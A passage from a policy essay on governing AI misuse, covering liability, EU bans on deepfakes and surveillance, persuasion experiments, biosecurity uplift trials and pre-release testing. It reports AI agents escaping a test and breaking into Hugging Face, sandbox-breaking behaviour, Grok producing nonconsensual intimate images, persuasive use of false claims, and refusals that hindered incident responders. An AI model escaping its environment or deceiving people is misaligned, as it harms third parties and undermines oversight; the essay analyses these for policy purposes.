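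Restricting models might also violate the US Constitution. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech in advance. Models produce text, so a rule that nobody may release one without permission might count as a prior restraint. Courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The free-speech objection is therefore stronger against a rule about which opinions a model may express than against one about its ability to break into a waterworks. Outside the United States, the strength of the objection depends on local law.

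Like drug approval, licensing may favour large companies. If only the most expensive training runs required a licence, most start-ups and universities would not need one, but the requirement might still keep them from catching up with those companies.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. No person intended the attack, so it was not misuse, but the defenders faced the same problem that a human attacker would have caused. They had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions and used AI agents to do it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

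The responders first tried American models, which refused to help. *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards hindered the defence. During the incident, the responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, now advises them to test such a model before they need it.

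Restrictions on access can do similar damage. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic shut off its newest models. More than 80 security leaders called the order reckless, arguing that attackers could find comparable abilities elsewhere, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Even Anthropic's own limited release left gaps. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that UK banks had not yet worked out access to Mythos.

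*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts early access for defenders as reasonable. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that everyone should get a model at once, because someone has to keep the model from everyone else while defenders have it. Leicht's *Cut Off* raises the opposite difficulty, that countries which planned to rely on widely available AI can no longer assume they will get the best models before attackers do.

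### Making developers pay

Product liability serves third parties better than a user's contract does, because it generally lets injured bystanders sue. Sacks warned developers in September 2026 that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He said he agreed with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and had just made a similar point.

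Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion attack from 3 to 1 per cent. It would prevent an average of $40 million of damage a year. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would buy the monitoring without an order from a regulator, but this incentive is easily lost.

| What the developer expects | Its average yearly saving | Does it pay $20 million for monitoring? |
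|---|---|---|
| It will pay for all the damage | $40 million | Yes |
| Courts will hold it liable in one case out of four | $10 million | No |
| It has only $500 million to lose | $10 million | No |
| An insurer will pay, and charges careful and careless firms alike | Nothing | No |

Courts may excuse a developer when a criminal used its model to harm someone. American judges often don't hold a defendant responsible for another person's deliberate crime unless the defendant should have foreseen it. A developer that publishes regular reports on misuse can hardly claim that the next case was unforeseeable, so its lawyers have a reason to want fewer reports. Victims must also prove which model the attacker used, and often they can't.

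European law is more favourable to victims. The EU's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). They cover software and don't require proof that the maker was careless. A maker whose product was defective can't escape liability by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. But the victim must normally still show a defect, and only individuals can claim, so a hospital that lost a month's income could not.

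Large attacks can also cost more than a developer owns. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. A small company that released an open-weight model would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so liability beyond its assets gives it no further reason to be careful. A company that does take the threat seriously may decide not to release the model at all, because it can't monitor the copies. Liability would then restrict open-weight models much as a licence would. Narayanan and Kapoor list this chilling effect among the limits of liability, along with uncertainty about causes. The EU exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

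Compulsory insurance could help with both problems if insurers charged careful developers less. Nineteenth-century boiler insurers inspected customers' boilers and refused to cover bad ones. But insurers dislike losses that hit many customers at once. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress agreed the next year to share the losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

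Nuclear power offers a way around this. American reactor operators must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and victims depend on Congress for anything beyond it.

### Harm that money can't repair

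A court can order a company to pay for a ruined computer system, but neither compensation nor punishing the attacker brings back people who died because a hospital lost power. Japan executed the leader of Aum Shinrikyo and twelve followers in 2018, 23 years after the Tokyo subway attack. The threat of punishment stops only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences, and hackers who work for a government have little to fear from another country's courts.

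Resilience is a better answer because much of it is in place before an attack, but it can take a long time to build. By late May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws found with Mythos in open-source projects, and Transformer reports that developers had patched 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. Transformer uses the figures to argue for giving defenders more access, but they are also evidence that access alone doesn't get many flaws fixed. Biological defence can be slower still. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took most of a year.

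Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds on some of this. In 2025 they argued that better tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance, and they call for urgent action. They admit that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in cybersecurity and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. This rule is easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack, where no outside criminal intervened, than to misuse by a customer.

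Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still do not support licensing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they continue to expect highly capable models to be widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blamed governments for this neglect. They argued that a president can restrict one company with a single order, whereas resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Washington is bad at all three. This explanation is candid, but it weakens their case in the short run. If the defences will take years to build, a government has more reason to restrict the most dangerous models in the meantime.

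### Would rules hand the race to China?

Sacks has another reason to oppose a general pause. He told CBS News that China would not stop and would "race ahead" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The law professor Gilad Abiri rejects this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which identifies three assumptions behind the claim that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead: that the lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that winning this way makes the country safer.

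He thinks all three are false. According to figures he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that abolishes its safeguards to gain such a short lead soon faces a rival with the same abilities, and is less protected against criminals and terrorists. If each government copies the other in abolishing safeguards, both countries end up more exposed than before.

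Abiri's evidence that good rules can help innovation is less convincing, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges. A short lead also doesn't prove that slowing down is harmless, since a country that stands still could fall behind just as quickly. His argument is better suited to defending modest safeguards, such as screening DNA orders and reporting incidents, than a long halt to development. Narayanan and Kapoor support both safeguards. They also agree with him that AI capabilities spread fast, but they conclude that governments should focus on defence, while Abiri concludes that governments can regulate developers without losing much.

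## Misuse against groups: surveillance, repression and mass persuasion

Backups, which can help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, can't help a woman whose colleagues have seen a realistic fake nude of her. In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to its chatbot, Grok. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls followed. According to The Record, Grok generated millions of intimate images without consent.

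This was societal-scale harm by Critch and Russell's definition, because it reached so many people. Yet nobody fell ill, no power station failed and nobody used a weapon. Under California's incident-reporting law, the humiliation of a million people would not count. Other abuses of groups are just as easy to miss. Voters misled by a chatbot may never notice, and if police identify everyone at a protest, each person may lose only the confidence to attend the next one.

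### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a law against such abuses. Its Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*. Most of the bans have limits or exceptions.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
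| Scoring people by their social behaviour or personal traits | Applies only if the resulting treatment is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour |
| Predicting crime from someone's profile or personality alone | Systems may support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Covers untargeted scraping only |
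| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawful datasets; some police work |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Listed searches and threats |

The exceptions for police matter most to people who fear their own government. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people or to prevent a terrorist attack. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* also allows them to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve the search first, but even a search for one suspect scans everyone who walks past the cameras.

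The ban also does not cover delayed recognition, so police who film a demonstration and identify the faces the next day come under the act's rules for "high-risk" systems instead. Those rules won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The ban in *Article 5* on inferring race or religion has a worrying exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Courts may read the exception narrowly, but police are among those most likely to track a minority. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the rule on live recognition restricts police use but not sale. A European company can therefore sell such a system to police abroad, subject to export rules on surveillance technology.

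The police-related bans rest on the EU's powers over data protection and the others on its powers over the internal market, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains. The difference matters because Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU policing law, so the police-related bans don't fully bind them. None of the act applies to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

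Data-protection law fills some of the gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people and to information about their religion, politics or sex life. Anyone processing this data needs explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. Victims can claim compensation for distress without proving a financial loss. A separate EU directive covers police records.

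Enforcement is harder when the offender is abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database of more than 30 billion photographs. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

### The ban on fake intimate images

After the Grok scandal, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. They cover realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material.

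A company may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a general-purpose system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, unless the company has taken reasonable precautions. Precautions suggested in the law include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. The company must also respond when people report a way around them.

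The law is better suited to protecting third parties than drug approval is, because its test is what users can do to other people with a product. Safeguards need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art and make the abuse sufficiently unlikely. For open-source systems, later corrections need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, so a developer that can't recall its copies may have few duties after release.

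The prohibition still misses some of the abuse that prompted it. One of the Grok fakes showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. The new law probably wouldn't cover that image, because it excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

The AI Act's rules for users also exclude private, non-professional use, so the case of a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires governments to criminalise the public sharing of harmful sexual fakes, but they have until June 2027 to comply, and the directive doesn't require them to punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it.

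Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small firms. An undressing-app company with sales of €1 million a year could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense.

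On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank that Politico cited. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline. The European Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. That may work faster than pursuing each app's owner, because most customers find apps through a few large companies.

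### What the persuasion experiments found

Europe's ban on manipulation is harder to apply to politics, because trying to change people's minds is a normal part of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI has become. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, and several of the researchers are based there. In four experiments, 6,923 participants, mostly paid online volunteers in Britain, held 18,978 text conversations.

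In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The table gives the effect of each group of human persuaders compared with the control group, and AI's lead over that group of persuaders.

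| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

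AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

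In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI raised average donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

These results don't show that AI can swing an election. The researchers didn't measure votes, and agreeing with a policy is a much smaller change than switching parties. Participants were also paid to hold the conversation, whereas most voters would leave it. When the team followed up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

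If a campaign got one voter in 50 to sit through such a conversation and permanently changed the votes of 2 per cent of those who did, it would change 28 votes out of 70,000. That might be enough in a close contest, but the other side could use AI too.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs a popular one already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Limits on false claims might do more, though someone would have to decide what is false, and in an election that shouldn't be the government.

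### When the government is the offender

Governments have long been able to collect more information than their staff could read. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. If an analyst needs ten minutes to read what one person wrote that day, it takes about 21,000 analysts working eight hours a day to keep up with a million people. With a capable AI model, a government needs far fewer people, and it no longer has to find thousands who are willing to do the work.

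Existing law often rests on the assumption that reading through data takes a lot of work. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays by Stanford scholars, Curt Langlotz notes that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" more broadly than American regulations define it. The rules might stop an agency from gathering data on citizens but allow it to buy similar data from a company and analyse it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, writes in the same collection that the US government already buys such data, and that developers' own choices are what keep language models from being used to profile people.

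Human-rights treaties are better suited to this problem because they bind governments. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin after he rode the metro with a cardboard figure of a detained activist. They had apparently used facial recognition to find him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and was ignoring the court's judgments.

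Other governments may not help either. In 2022 the UN's human-rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, which included intensive electronic surveillance, might amount to crimes against humanity. The UN Human Rights Council then voted 19 to 17 not to debate the report.

Even in the EU, each government decides how far regulators can fine its own public authorities under the AI Act. Independent courts, journalists and opposition parties therefore matter more against misuse by governments than the size of the fine.

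### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its AI by contract. It refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to keep its products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also dropped its contract with Anthropic and signed one with OpenAI.

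The Pentagon argued that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Amy Zegart, another of the Stanford contributors, compares Anthropic to a fighter-jet parts maker demanding a veto over how pilots use the plane. She calls the company's talk of mass surveillance fear-mongering, because the Pentagon never said it intended to break the law.

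Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the dangers. A federal court in California agreed in August, finding that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and permanently blocking it (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law, under which the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

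Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the second designation remains in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company considering a contractual ban on surveillance has to weigh that risk.

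Zegart has a point that an unelected company shouldn't set defence policy. But her assurance that the law limits surveillance depends on what the law prohibits, and Langlotz's example of purchased data suggests that a great deal may be lawful. Anthropic's clause also gave weak protection to the people it was meant to help, who were not parties to the contract, couldn't enforce it and had no say if the company dropped it. A law that limits the analysis of purchased data would protect them whichever model the Pentagon used. Senator Ron Wyden has introduced a bipartisan bill to restrict purchases of such data for domestic intelligence.

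### Borrowing from arms control and public health

Article 5 already resembles arms control because it mostly bans purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This works well for an app advertised for undressing people in photos, because its purpose is obvious. It works less well for face recognition, because police can use the same cameras to find a lost child or a protester, and only the search records show who was searched for. A ban on tracking dissidents would therefore need inspectors from outside the police who can read those records. States inspect each other's chemical plants because they fear attack, but they have less reason to insist on seeing how another country treats its own citizens.

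Public health methods can find injuries that are too small or too embarrassing for victims to report. If researchers anonymously surveyed 2,000 randomly chosen pupils and 2 per cent said that someone had made a sexual fake of them, the true rate would probably be between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. That is precise enough for a repeat survey a few years later to show whether the rate had doubled, without anyone reading the pupils' messages. Researchers can also check which undressing apps are still on sale, or ask voters what chatbots told them about an election.

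Surveys can't identify the offenders, though, and monitoring users to find them may become another form of surveillance. The EU's new rules mention abuse detection as a possible safeguard against fake nudes, but require it to comply with privacy law. Elsewhere, a government that treats criticism as extremism could order developers to report users who ask how to organise a protest, and classifiers built to find hackers could be retrained to find those users. Legislators can reduce the danger by listing the crimes that developers must report, requiring a court order before a developer hands over a name, and setting a date for deleting old records. A government that controls its courts could ignore these limits, so people living under one are safer if the developer keeps few records. But keeping fewer records would also make it harder to trace an operation like GTG-1002.

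## Can misuse be tested for before release and contained after it?

A regulator that approves a product before sale relies on tests to find dangers and on the power to withdraw the product to correct its mistakes. The FDA needs both because trials can miss rare reactions.

AI approval would also need both tests before release and the power to withdraw a model afterwards. Suppose a regulator's tests catch 95 per cent of dangerous models, and developers submit 20 dangerous models over several years. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the regulator can withdraw a model, that mistake lasts until somebody notices it; otherwise it is permanent. If the tests catch very little, the regulator learns about each danger only after it has hurt people.

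Public-health and infrastructure governance can work even when a model wasn't tested before release and can't be contained afterwards. A hospital that can restore its files from backups is better off even if nobody tested the attacker's AI model and nobody can switch it off.

### Capability, uplift and safeguards

Tests for misuse measure three things: what a model can do on its own (capability), how much better a particular person does with the model than without it (uplift), and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A high score on one is weak evidence about the other two.

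AI models can score much higher on their own than novices do when using them, as the Virology Capabilities Test shows. It has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Novices who used AI models scored 28 per cent.

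The novices' score of 28 per cent comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues. Ten people without a scientific background did its written and multiple-choice tests, so the score is probably based on ten people at most. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did the longer computing tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate over all eight sets of tasks as novices with only the internet.

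None of these figures measures whether the public version of a model would answer such questions or refuse them. That depends on its safeguards, which need to be tested separately.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of Zhang's tasks were on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people who have to handle cells and liquids. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-author explained why the trial was run. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

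The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

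The five tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The main outcome was completing all three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so.

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Even so, both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource.

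Few people completed the hardest tasks, so the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI moderately lowering the success rate, not changing it, or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the low rates observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had also expected higher rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 virologists,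 biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

Still, uplift was much larger on the computer tasks than in laboratory work, and newer models can't be the reason, because both studies used models from roughly the same generation.

### Would newer models help more?

Some people concluded from the trial that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that no text can teach. Others concluded that the models were not good enough yet.

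*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers some evidence for the second view. The team, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right fragments from a set of 17, which a good model should be able to do from the sequences alone. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had asked for several and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

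That changes the apparent success rate in the lab from 12 in 56, about 21 per cent, to 12 in 29, about 41 per cent. The second figure may be too high for novices in general, since people who spotted the right fragments may also have been more careful in the lab. But the difference suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

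This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure how much. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by early December, and the earlier trials are too small to help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, whose results tended to favour AI.

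Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Their volunteers had an easier task than real attackers because they didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials in secret. But they couldn't study at home, and the models had no extra software to check designs or run equipment. Most attackers worth worrying about would also spend more than eight weeks on the work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells by themselves.

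Timing is the bigger obstacle to using such trials for approval. The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released while the volunteers were still working. A regulator that required a full trial for every release would delay each model by most of a year. It could instead require a trial only when computer tests suggested a large jump in capability, and apply the results to later models.

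Britain may be well placed to run the next trial. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Up to two-thirds of the lab's money could therefore come from companies whose models it might study, so it will need firm rules about who decides what it publishes.

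### Attacks on a simulated network

Testing for cyber misuse is faster because a computer network is easier to imitate than a laboratory. Evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network with real weaknesses, and have a model attack it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported testing Claude Mythos Preview on a range that takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The model completed the range in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

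The range had no security staff watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the intruder at step five and disconnect the machine. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 operators by noticing unusual activity, the kind of detection this range leaves out. Builders also make sure a range has a route to the goal, which a real network may lack.

A range can also understate the danger. It tests the model on a single network, but a criminal can try thousands of companies and needs only one with poor security. If a model could break into 1 per cent of well-run companies, a criminal who used it against 300 of them would break into three on average.

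Newer models are much better at finding software flaws. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown (NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). These numbers measure capability on only one part of an attack, and don't show how often either model could get through a defended network undetected.

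### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic sort their models by how dangerous their abilities are and require certain safeguards at each level. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and does the same for Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
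|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High, one level below the top | Below CB-2, the higher of two levels |
| Cyber | Critical, the top level | Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity engineering; no comparable grade |
| Outside testers before release | SecureBio, for biology | UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design |
| Who decides the level | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, explains the two levels. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 "with some uncertainty". The High level for biology in OpenAI's 2025 framework is close to CB-1. The two companies therefore broadly agree that their best models may help people make known biological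 weapons but can't yet replace the experts needed to develop new ones.

The evidence behind that conclusion is mixed. In Anthropic's exercise, experts used Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, a less capable model. But no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 misjudged which ideas were new. OpenAI let two pandemic scientists question a version of GPT-6.2 that had no safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the scientists found it struggled to combine known biology into new threats.

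Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but asks what result would have met it. OpenAI also admits, in a passage Turner quotes, that it has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" in a test where GPT-6.2 ran a simulated laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. Revising a threshold can be sensible, since the science is young. But a drug company has to specify its outcomes before a trial starts, so that it can't choose a passing mark after seeing the results. An AI regulator should at least require developers to set their thresholds before testing.

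A high rating also doesn't determine who gets the model. In early November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. About two weeks later it put GPT-6.2, with comparable abilities, on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That is true only if attackers can get past the public version's safeguards, so the strength of those safeguards matters more here than the rating.

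### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model. One had its full safeguards, and another had no classifiers, so only the model's training could make it refuse. A third had no biological safeguards, which let SecureBio measure capability separately.

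The version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The full product had refused them all along, so ordinary users would not have noticed the change. But refusal training is the backup if someone gets past the classifiers, and it would be the only safeguard left if someone stole the model and ran it without them.

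This is good evidence that outside testing is worth having, although OpenAI could have ignored the warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers still have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of such tests. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, but financial auditors have similar interests and are still useful.

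Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true. That suits AI models, which change often. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor and is just as hard to abuse. An audit of the old classifiers can't confirm that the new ones prevent abuse as well.

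### Why a passed test proves little

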